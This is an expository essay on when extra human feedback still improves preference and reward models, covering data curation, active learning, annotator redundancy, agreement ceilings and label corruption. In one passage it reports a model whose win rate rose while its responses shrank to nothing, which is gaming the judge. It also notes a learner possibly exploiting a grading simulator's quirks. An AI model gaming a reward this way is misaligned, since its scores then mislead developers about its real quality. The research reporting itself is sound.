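If AI systems can label preference data themselves, additional human labels might stop improving preference models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested ways of dividing the labelling between humans and AI systems. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after a two-stage process.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI system run any code. They could consult AI tools but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. Where its predictions were wrong or uncertain, they looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data. A group of language models then labelled these, using relevant human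 decisions as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no new human work. A reward model trained only on human-checked pairs helped select which of the tens of millions of remaining pairs to keep.

In an experiment on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs did not improve the reward model beyond its starting point, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

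Liu and colleagues also measured how much each kind of curation added in the first round. Selection by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human selection raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI judges similar human-checked examples improved their curation by 0.9 points, so one human decision could guide the labelling of many other pairs. Most of the improvement in that round depended on a small amount of human input.

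Human labels do not always produce better reward models than AI labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained reward models on either 20,000 examples with careful human ratings or 240,000 with ratings from a GPT model. With Gemma 2B as the base, the human ratings gave the better score on the benchmark RewardBench, 55.8 against 50.6, where guessing would give about 50. With the larger Mistral 7B, the AI ratings did better, 76.3 against 66.0. The two datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who did the rating. It does rule out a fixed ratio at which AI labels can replace human ones, because twelve AI ratings for each human rating were too few to match the human-rated data with Gemma 2B but more than enough with Mistral 7B.

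Several methods from 2026 don't use annotators. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains models to judge the steps of a solution without step labels or an answer key, and reports results competitive with models trained on expert annotations. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on what users write in real conversations. These models match or beat conventional reward models without any purchased comparisons, though they still depend on unpaid human feedback.

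In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) go further for systems that handle images. They train a small scoring layer to prefer original captions to altered ones, such as a caption about two brown horses beside a red fence with "red" changed to "blue". They use labelled data only to choose which part of the underlying network the scoring layer reads. The largest version beat GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by 6.6 points on one benchmark and roughly matched it on two others.

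Yet even without annotators, someone still had to decide which changes to a caption count as errors, and that decision had large effects. Li and colleagues trained two scoring layers on different halves of the edits. The two tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations, which are claims about things that are not in the image. When the researchers retrained a scoring layer on the captioning model's own mistakes, as found by automatic checks, it helped reduce hallucinations in the captions but did worse on every reward benchmark. Developers therefore could not rely on the benchmark to choose what the reward should measure.

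### From votes to standards

A generic label records a person's unaided choice between two ordinary replies. Additional generic labels quickly lose value because earlier votes, free user feedback or an AI judge can often supply the same information. People also check claims, notice faults that nobody listed and decide what a good answer should contain. The evidence that generic labels lose value does not apply to these kinds of judgment.

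Liu and colleagues came close to testing the difference directly. The same annotators curated three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose to 71.4. When they also had a description of the task and guidelines for judging that particular pair, it rose to 72.1. With the full procedure, including search engines and AI tools, it reached 74.2. The initial quality of the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided votes could be noise, but the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure could not plausibly be noise. The larger gain reflects what annotators can do with good tools and enough time to use them, so it cannot show how well they would do alone.

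Meta had already changed what it asked of annotators once, during the Llama 2 project. It first paid them to write example answers, and stopped after collecting 27,540. When its researchers examined 180 examples, they found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. This suggested that Meta could shift more effort to comparing answers, since people who can no longer write a better answer than the model may still be able to tell which of two is better. Comparisons lose value when both answers look good at a glance. A person can then add more by checking the answers thoroughly or writing down what to check for. If a pharmacist tells the clinic that every reply about painkillers must ask what else the patient is taking, that standard applies to thousands of later replies, whereas a vote between two replies might never reveal the reason for the choice.

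AI companies are still buying expertise on a large scale. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. One of them, Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or over $130 each on average. That total does not separate ratings from written standards or other work, so it doesn't show how far buyers have moved from ratings to standards, but it does show that they expect human knowledge to be worth paying for. Their spending can keep growing even as each additional judgment on a given task becomes less valuable, as long as they keep finding tasks on which the models have had little feedback.

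## Does choosing the right questions keep feedback informative?

A label on an unfamiliar kind of case can be hundreds of times as informative to a learner as another label on a familiar kind. If developers could find the unfamiliar cases in advance and ask people only about those, feedback would lose its value more slowly. Active learning uses an algorithm to try to find these cases. Two studies from spring 2026 had conflicting results on whether this works for language models. In one, a system that included active learning reduced the number of judgments needed by more than 90%. In the other, active learning did no better overall than picking pairs at random.

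### Asking where models disagree

In the simplest method, uncertainty sampling, people give feedback on the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) lists three ways to measure uncertainty: the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, how far the probability of the most likely answer is from 100%, and entropy. When people choose between two replies, all three measures select the same pair, the one where each reply's predicted probability of being chosen is closest to 50%.

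But that 50% may reflect either label noise or epistemic uncertainty. Developers can separate the two with an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same labels but start from different random settings. The models tend to disagree only where those labels don't determine the prediction.

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant which painkiller she can take. The assistant drafts several replies, and a pharmacist could be asked to compare any two of them. For each pair, five models predict the probability that the pharmacist will prefer the first draft. When the drafts differ only in their greeting, all five models predict 50%. When the first draft asks what else the patient is taking and the second doesn't, they predict 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%. When the first draft is polite and the second is rude, all five predict 97%.

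The models' predictions average 50% for both of the first two pairs, so uncertainty sampling cannot choose between them. The models disagree only about the second pair, which has an expected information gain of 0.32 bits, compared with zero for the others. The algorithm therefore sends the pharmacist that pair, and the models train on her answer. A model that gave her choice a probability of 10% gets an update nine times as strong as one that gave it 90%, so their predictions move closer together. In the next round, the models will probably disagree most about something else.

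Uncertainty sampling can also keep selecting similar cases and neglect others. In an example from *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (2020), it found one boundary between two classes and kept selecting cases near it. It would have selected cases from a region with no labels only after using up every other case. Zhao and Jun produced a similar failure with 60 clear comparisons and 40 close ones that resembled each other. Uncertainty sampling selected the close ones for labeling, left its estimates for many of the clear ones imprecise, and did much worse than random selection.

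Reducing uncertainty everywhere also wastes labels. Zhao and Jun consider a learner that must find the winner in each of d unrelated comparisons. One comparison has a small margin ε, and the rest are clear. A method that always asks about the least precise estimate needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps returning to comparisons it has already settled. Their method, which moves on once a winner is clear, needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a margin of 0.1, that is roughly 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

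### A tenfold saving with a simulated judge

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) applied ensemble disagreement to a language model with 9 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, which gave 120 possible pairs. One hundred small networks, called heads, predicted the choice in every pair. They all took as input the same larger model's internal representation of each response. The algorithm requested feedback on the pair for which the heads' predictions varied most. After each batch of 64 choices, it updated the reward model, the heads and the language model.

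Heads that train on the same labels might also make similar predictions about cases outside their training data. To prevent this, each head includes a random network that never changes. The rest of the head learns to compensate for this network where there are labels, but the random networks keep the heads' predictions different elsewhere.

In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The heads disagreed least about the pair of responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." A judge's choice within the first pair would show little more than which wording the judge prefers, while a choice within the second would show which answer the judge thinks is right.

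With fewer than 20,000 choices, the full system matched a conventional offline system that used 200,000. The two systems differed in much more than how they selected pairs. The offline system collected all its choices on responses from the original model, then trained a reward model, and then the learner. The full system collected choices on the learner's latest responses, and trained the learner on the responses the reward model scored best and worst in each set of 16. It also added a small positive constant to every training signal, because performance otherwise collapsed after a while.

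A third system isolates the effect of selection fairly well. It had all these features and drew the same number of responses per prompt, but asked about a random pair. It also had a simpler reward head, though Asghari and colleagues report that a more complex one did not improve it. This online system beat the offline one, and the system that selected pairs by disagreement did better still. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, from the newsletter The Salt, also concludes that updating online helps but does not close the gap. Asghari and colleagues plot the difference but do not state how many labels selection alone saved, so the tenfold figure reflects the combined effect of all the features.

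They also extrapolate from fitted curves to predict a thousandfold saving, with a million choices matching a billion collected offline. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve would have to hold for 5,000 times as many choices as anyone collected. Savings in labels can also overstate the improvement in behaviour. When performance rises with the logarithm of the number of labels, a tenfold saving improves performance only as much as doubling the dataset a little over three times.

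### Random pairs do as well

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. They trained four models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. They used direct preference optimisation on fresh pairs of each model's own responses, with judges ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5.

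They first selected the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the learner gives its own responses a low probability on average. From these, they then took the response pairs with the largest difference between the scores implied by the learner's own probabilities.

Oh and colleagues compared random and active selection across 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs of each method per combination. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of them, although many of the differences were small. When GPT-5 judged the 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with active selection, so active selection did not improve on the starting model.

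A high win rate did not always mean that the learner had improved. In one case, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. When Gemma trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The results varied widely between runs because only some runs collapsed. With active selection, average accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting value.

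This protection was unreliable. With the weakest judge on general instructions, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs. With a stronger judge on the same task, Gemma lost more than 9 points with both methods.

Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of asking and updating, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. Three extra minutes of computing might be worthwhile if they reduced the number of judgments a pharmacist had to make, but Oh and colleagues found no consistent sign that they did.

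### Why the results differ

Asghari and colleagues chose questions on which an ensemble disagreed about what the judge would choose. Oh and colleagues first used entropy, which measures how much the learner's responses vary. This variation may have little to do with how well the learner predicts preferences. A request for a poem can produce high entropy even if the learner can predict exactly which poem the reader will prefer. Their second step favours pairs where the learner already scores one response much higher than the other. Their result is therefore weak evidence against choosing questions on which an ensemble disagrees.

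Ensembles don't always do well. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used a similar ensemble to choose between responses from 30 language models, again with a language model as judge. They then trained models on the resulting datasets, some by direct preference optimisation and others as reward models. The table shows the improvement in average benchmark score over the starting model. The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant.

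| Rule for choosing the pair | Direct preference optimisation | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the choice | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that are both likely to be best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest gap in quality that the ensemble considers plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large model's response against a small model's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

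Choosing the pairs with the greatest uncertainty worked worse than choosing pairs at random for direct preference optimisation, and about the same for reward models. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap between the two responses worked much better for both. For direct preference optimisation, training on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs worked better than training on 60,000 random ones.

A separate reward model could therefore be part of the explanation, because it can use a label on a puzzling pair to score thousands of other responses. Direct preference optimisation trains the learner on only the two responses, so a pair of equally good or equally bad ones gives it little to imitate or avoid. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model, and the versions they tried without one were not competitive, while Oh and colleagues did not use one. But Melikidze and colleagues found no significant benefit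 from uncertainty even for reward models, so having one does not guarantee that the method will work.

Earlier work also suggests that the best rule depends on what the labels will train. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) got their best results by randomly drawing two sets of scores from an ensemble and comparing the top-scoring response from each. This needed far fewer queries than simpler methods, but the labels updated only a reward model, not the language model. Melikidze and colleagues tested the same rule, the third in the table, and it did worse than random selection for both uses. It found good responses, as intended, but often paired one strong answer with another.

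Large gaps can help even when the judge's answer is easy to predict. The model trained on the finished dataset was not the ensemble that had chosen the pairs, so it could still learn from verdicts the ensemble could predict. The last row of the table is the extreme case, because nobody judged those pairs, and it gave the best result for direct preference optimisation. Much of the benefit of choosing pairs well can therefore come from the contrast between the responses rather than from the feedback.

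Choosing prompts by the same principle has had smaller effects. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, kept the prompts where a reward model's predictions for pairs of responses were furthest from 50%. They prove that prompts with predictions near 50% can produce only small updates in direct preference optimisation. Training on the top half of the prompts beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on a chat benchmark that corrects for length. In another test, training on the top tenth of a dataset gave a win rate of 37.0%, while training on the full dataset peaked at 36.5%. An AI model produced the labels in that test, although Guo and colleagues call them human.

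A learner may also be uncertain about something it doesn't need to know. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good response and two equally bad ones. The method they criticise favours the bad responses because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one, but it then compares them with each other, which cannot reduce that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the learner stays well below its best possible result for a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by the penalty for drift. If that ratio is 10, the delay is about 11,000 comparisons. They propose comparing a response from the learner's current version with one from its previous version, so that each comparison reduces the uncertainty that prompted it.

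Oh and colleagues explain their own result differently, suggesting that modern models learn so much before preference training that even random pairs of their responses are informative enough. This may be part of the explanation, but the 9-billion-parameter model that benefited from selection had the same kind of pretraining. The small difference in size between that model and a 7-billion-parameter one is also an unlikely cause. The studies differed more in their data. Oh and colleagues used 10,000 examples per task, while Asghari and colleagues had 200,000 prompts and predicted that their system's advantage would grow with more choices. Neither study shows what would happen with today's largest models.

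The selection rule and the presence of a reward model explain more of the conflict between the two studies than pretraining or model size does. Testing this properly would require running both selection rules on the same learner, with and without a reward model, which neither study did.

Neither study used human judges. Asghari and colleagues simulated theirs with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It converted each difference in score into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, then made a random choice with that probability. Its noise therefore took exactly the form the learner assumed, whereas people get tired and make shared mistakes. A selector might also send people the pairs they find hardest to judge. The same simulator graded the finished learners, so any of its quirks they had learned would have raised their scores. Asghari and colleagues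 did not report a separate test of general ability, the kind of test Oh and colleagues used to detect collapse.

Some evidence comes from human choices. Zhao and Jun tested their method on comparisons that people had made for Anthropic, and it predicted unseen choices better than random selection and four other methods. But their learner was a single trainable layer on top of a fixed language model. And because the choices already existed, the test could not show how well people judge the pairs that an algorithm picks for them.

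### Errors the learner is sure of

Uncertainty sampling selects examples on which a model has low confidence, so it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call low-confidence errors known unknowns and high-confidence errors unknown unknowns. In their example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may ignore noses and whiskers. It will then confidently label a white dog as a cat, and uncertainty sampling will not select the picture for a person to label.

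An ensemble may not help, because all its models learned from the same photographs. In Asghari and colleagues' system, the heads also share one underlying model, so if it misses a distinction, all 100 heads are likely to miss it. The heads' random parts make them disagree about cases that look unfamiliar, but if the underlying model relies on colour, a white dog looks like an ordinary cat and the heads will probably agree about it.

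The clinic's assistant could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it has learned from thousands of verdicts on replies about appointments that people prefer short ones. All five models might then give a short answer about painkillers a 97% chance of being preferred to a longer one that asks what else the patient is taking. Because the models agree, the algorithm would send the pharmacist a different pair. Nobody could tell from her verdicts on the pairs she did receive how often the assistant's confident predictions were wrong.

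Choosing pairs with large predicted gaps lets a judge contradict some confident predictions. But this also depends on the candidates. If none of the assistant's drafts asks about other medicines, comparing them can't show that a good reply should ask about them.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose looking for errors among the predictions a model is confident about. Their method groups similar cases with similar confidence, and a person checks one case from each group. It then samples mostly from groups where errors have been found, and occasionally from the others. Suppose the assistant is confident about 2,000 replies, including 100 about painkillers, and the only errors are in 20 of the painkiller replies. Random checks would find an average of one error per 100 replies, while checks within the painkiller group would find one in every five.

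In tests on text and image classifiers, the approach worked for several kinds of biased training data. It relies on errors clustering together and on the available features separating those clusters from other cases. If the features cannot do that, no search method will do better than checking confident cases at random.

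## When is another annotator's opinion redundant?

Developers must decide how many people should judge each reply. A second annotator may catch the first one's mistake, but the same money could be spent on a first judgment of another reply. Which is better depends mainly on how often annotators are wrong and whether they are wrong about the same replies. It also depends on whether there is a right answer.

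### One more label or one more item?

Suppose every reply from the clinic's assistant is simply good or bad, and each annotator judges it correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The majority of three annotators is right with probability

3q² − 2q³

If q is 70%, the majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, the majority of five 83.7% and the majority of seven 87.4%. The first annotator improves on a coin toss by 20 points, the next two add 8.4 points between them, and the two after that add 5.3.

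Adding only a second annotator does not improve accuracy. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, the pair is too, because the decision stands when they agree and a coin toss has to break the tie when they disagree. The second vote still provides information. If good and bad replies are equally common, the first verdict on a reply provides 0.12 bits of information and the second adds 0.10. With annotators who are right 95% of the time, the figures are 0.71 and 0.17. A second opinion is therefore almost as informative as a first opinion on a new reply when annotators are poor, but far less informative when they are good.

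Experiments on training data roughly fit this. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) found that some decision-tree learners did better with many labels per example than with single labels on more examples, provided the labels were very noisy. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) contrasts that result with one from Chen and colleagues (2021), who fine-tuned language models on labels with realistic noise and found that new examples helped more than extra labels on the same examples.

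*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how fast repeated votes lose value, using three collections of conversations that people had labelled for emotion. The first extra vote on an item improved the forecast of its panel's votes by 0.58 nats in two collections and 0.18 in the third. The second extra vote improved it by only about a third as much. In simulations with a fixed budget, spreading votes over many items beat concentrating them on a few in all 15 settings.

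Dorner and Hardt themselves study testing rather than training. A developer has two programs that sort replies into good and bad, and wants to know which is more accurate. The better program's expected lead on each item is proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the item's label is right. For a single annotator who is right 70% of the time, 2q − 1 is 0.4. A majority of three raises it to 0.57, which is 1.42 times as much. But the same number of labels covers three times as many items if each item gets only one, and tripling the sample makes a lead √3, or 1.73, times easier to distinguish from noise. A majority of three never increases the lead more than 1.5-fold, so on this rough calculation single labels are the better choice however accurate the annotators are. Dorner and Hardt prove the result for large budgets, and their search of nearly five billion settings found single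 labels consistently best for small ones. The main practical exception is a test whose items are expensive even before anyone labels them.

Other researchers give the opposite advice. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten judgments per item were too few for a reproducible comparison of two models, and that on a fixed budget it can be better to collect as many as 100 per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted simulated annotators to five real datasets. On every dataset, at least one measure of performance gave reliable comparisons with 1,000 judgments or fewer in total, nearly always with more than ten per item. Extra annotators helped most with measures that compare the full distribution of human answers with the model's. In both sets of simulations, each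 model gave as many answers per item as there were annotators, so part of the benefit may come from sampling the models more thoroughly.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one right answer, the one a majority of all annotators would give, while Homan, Pandita and their colleagues treat the spread of answers as the truth. A clinic that wants to know which of two programs catches more medical errors should buy one judgment per reply. But it has to show a particular greeting to many patients to learn how divided they are over it.

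### Annotators who share mistakes

The majority-vote arithmetic assumes that annotators err independently, which is generous to them. They read the same instructions, and many of them favour long answers. If the errors of any two annotators have correlation ρ, the average of n ratings is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. At ρ = 0.5, five annotators count as 1.7 and a hundred count as 1.98. Two annotators whose errors are unrelated are worth slightly more than that hundred. However many annotators there are, they never count as more than 1/ρ.

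Shared errors also make majority votes less accurate, by an amount that depends on how the errors are shared. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time, but on half of the replies they all react to the same cue, so they are right or wrong together. They judge the other half independently. The majority of five is then right 77% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of three fully independent annotators. On the replies with the shared cue, a sixth annotator from the same group would give the same judgment as the first five.

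*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports simulations of people marking objects in images. Its measure of consensus rose steeply with the first few annotators and levelled off after six to eight. When the annotators split into two sizeable groups with different conventions, the score fell, even with more annotators. The measure is based on agreement, so annotators who all made the same mistake would still score well.

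Annotators also carry habits from one item to the next, such as rating everything harshly. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares simulations that include these habits with simulations that treat every judgment as independent. For one measure of error, including the habits raised the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety. The number rose from 9 to 20 on a set of possibly toxic comments, where separate teams handled separate batches. A developer who ignores such habits will overestimate how reliable the data is.

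Developers can also weight votes by each annotator's accuracy. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. In its simplest form, it starts by treating the majority answer on each item as correct. It then estimates how often each annotator is right, recalculates the answers with more weight on the accurate annotators, and repeats the last two steps until the answers stop changing. The best weight for someone who is right with probability q is ln(q/(1 − q)). This is 2.2 for an annotator who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one annotator at 90% can outvote five at 60%.

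The method needs no answer key, but it too assumes that annotators make independent errors. If four receptionists share a false belief about a painkiller and the pharmacist knows better, the method will probably rate the pharmacist as unreliable, even though her opinion is the least redundant of the five.

### Does disagreement limit a model's accuracy?

Many researchers assume that a model cannot predict people's labels better than people agree with one another. A developer who believes in this supposed limit, called the agreement ceiling, has no reason to buy more labels after reaching it. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) takes the ceiling as its main hypothesis.

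Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, apply the idea to long AI-written research reports. Experts from a pool of 16 compared 5,651 pairs of reports, three experts to a pair. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Lv and colleagues then trained a model to write grading criteria for each question. A second model applied the criteria and picked the report that the experts preferred in 65.7% of test pairs. Lv and colleagues call 71.4% "a practical upper bound" and attribute most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

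The 71.4% measures how often one expert matches another, and the 65.7% measures how often the model matches the majority of three experts, which is an easier target. An expert matched her own panel's majority about 86% of the time, because all three experts match it when they are unanimous and two of the three match it otherwise. That figure is inflated because her own vote helped make the majority, but it shows that 71.4% is not the human score on the model's test.

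Whether a model could exceed 71.4% depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose every pair has a better report, and each expert independently identifies it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.714

which makes q about 83%. The majority of three would then be right 92% of the time, and a perfect judge would score 92% on the test, some 20 points above the supposed bound. The model's 65.7% would mean that it identifies the better report 69% of the time, well behind a single expert. Most of its errors would be its own fault.

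Suppose instead that about 57% of the pairs are toss-ups, on which each expert in effect flips a coin, and that the experts always agree on the rest. Two experts would again agree 71.4% of the time. No model could match more than half of the coin flips on average, so the best possible score would also be 71.4%, and Lv and colleagues would be right.

Three votes per pair cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict that experts will be unanimous on 57% of pairs. Five votes could, because panels of five should split 3–2 on 20% of pairs if every expert is right 83% of the time, but on 36% if the disagreement comes from toss-ups. Collecting two more opinions on a few hundred pairs might hardly improve the training labels, but it would show how much the model can still improve. Another check needs no new labels. If the model matches the majority clearly more than half the time on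 pairs that split 2–1, those pairs are not all toss-ups.

The truth is probably in between. Lv and colleagues deliberately paired two good reports for each question, which makes near-ties common. Agreement also varied by subject. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports that Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real systems in 2017 that agreed with human annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Richie and colleagues also simulated two noisy annotators and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's agreement with the annotators averaged 0.67, while their agreement with each other averaged 0.58. Each annotator followed a tendency but sometimes departed from it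 at random, whereas the model learned the tendency and always followed it. The model's agreement with the annotators could be higher than their agreement with each other even when they had different thresholds, but it was lower when they relied heavily on information the model did not have.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. For example, the perfect judge of research reports scores only 92%, although its true accuracy is 100%. The bound fails if the model has learned the annotators' shared mistakes, because it then gets credit for repeating them.

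A model that beats the human agreement rate is not necessarily better than people. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset with five human labels per item. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.72 between Claude 3 Sonnet, an early Anthropic model, and the human majority, and 0.70 among the people. On the 58% of items where all the people agreed, they scored 1.00 by definition and the model scored 0.83. On the most contested items, people scored 0.04 and the model 0.37. In the overall scores, the contested items had hidden the model's failures on the clear ones. Even random labels can seem reasonable on contested items, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third answer will match one of them. A developer should therefore check the unanimous items separately before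 deciding that a model has nothing more to learn from people.

### When people want different things

So far we have treated disagreement between annotators as noise. Annotators may also disagree because they want different things, in which case asking more of them still teaches the developer something about what people want.

In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, annotators who labelled the same message twice agreed with their own earlier label more than with other people's labels in all but one of the datasets. Carelessness would lower both kinds of agreement, so the gap suggests that annotators applied different standards. They may have held different values or just read the instructions differently.

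The question itself can also create disagreement. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) asked people which of two replies was more reasonable. Annotators struggled when both replies made sense, and the researchers concluded that forcing a choice added noise and lowered agreement. They removed the cause by asking instead whether each reply was reasonable, whereas adding annotators would only have averaged out some of the noise.

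In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement directly by collecting 25 human judgments of each response or pair of responses to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They compared the average ratings from these 31,250 judgments with scores from 56 language models, 6 reward models and 4 AI judges. The scores matched the human ratings markedly less well when annotators disagreed about the responses, and also when the responses were similar in quality. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the models had learned mostly from examples on which people agree.

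Part of that drop is probably statistical. When people are divided, their average ratings tend to bunch in the middle of the scale, and correlations shrink when the ratings vary less. But the practical problem remains. Jiang and colleagues point out that reward models give different scores to responses that people rate equally highly on average, so training pushes the learner towards one of several equally good answers.

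More annotators are useful here because a small panel is a poor measure of a divided public. If 60% of patients prefer a brief reply and 40% a detailed one, a panel of three patients will favour the detailed reply 35% of the time, and a panel of 25 will favour it about 15% of the time. A 2–1 vote is also compatible with almost any division of opinion, from near-unanimity to an even split.

Knowing who belongs to the 60% is more useful than knowing the exact percentage, because it would let the assistant match its style to the patient. The developer therefore needs to keep the individual votes and some record of who cast them. Another vote from a well-represented group adds little compared with what the first few votes from a group that nobody has asked can add.

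### Swapped choices and swapped labels

All of these calculations treat a vote as a sign of what the voter thinks. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their votes are reversed. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the choices, the next page showed the response the worker had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it. Workers noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers noticed none.

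The workers' explanations suggest that they had reasons for their original choices. In about a third of the swapped trials, the explanation matched the response the worker had chosen, even though the page displayed the other one. In 21%, it praised features of the displayed response, and most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match to either. Swaps were also hard to notice because the page showed one response without its label or the other response for comparison. The site had recorded each choice before the swap, so the experiment does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. But it suggests that asking annotators to confirm or explain a choice is a weak check on it. Asking a second annotator who has not seen the first one's answer is a better check.

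Wu then measured how many wrong labels a preference model can tolerate. He took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of them, and trained two small models on the result. He tracked the average gap between the scores the models gave to preferred and rejected responses. This gap fell by half with about 16% of labels swapped in the model with 86 million parameters, and with about 33% swapped in the one with 2 billion. Accuracy fell much less. The smaller model lost 0.9 points of accuracy with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%.

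A good preference model should produce some of this reduction in the gap. If a response would normally win 90% of its comparisons, randomly swapping 16% of labels reduces that to 77%, and under the Bradley–Terry formula its lead should shrink from 2.2 to 1.2. The response still leads, so accuracy holds up. Wu also used the preference models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, and the benefit declined as corruption increased. At 50% corruption, the labels contained no information and the picks were no better than random, yet the model's scores for its picks kept rising as the number of responses increased.

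The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Annotators are also most likely to err on close pairs, so a given error rate may do more harm in practice than it did when labels were swapped at random.

Repeated labelling can correct random errors. If each annotator independently picks the wrong response 16% of the time, the majority of three will be wrong about 7% of the time, at three times the cost. If a confusing screen leads most annotators to press the same wrong button, the majority will still be wrong, and the developer would do better to spend the money on fixing the screen.

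## Do human standards stay still?

Standard drift is a change over time in how people judge the same output. For example, a year later, an annotator may disagree with her own rating of a reply. In the steady-state calculation, each new label stayed informative no matter how many the learner already had, because the target kept moving. Whether drift has this effect in practice depends on whether people change how good a reply must be for them to accept it or which replies they prefer.

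### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Ordinary ratings cannot show drift in human standards clearly, because the system, its users and their requests all change together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on systems that did not change. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two language models and votes for the first, the second, a tie, or "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until after the vote. Many of the models were fixed versions, either dated snapshots that a company publishes as unchanging or models with published weights. From May 2023 to August 2024, visitors cast 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these fixed models.

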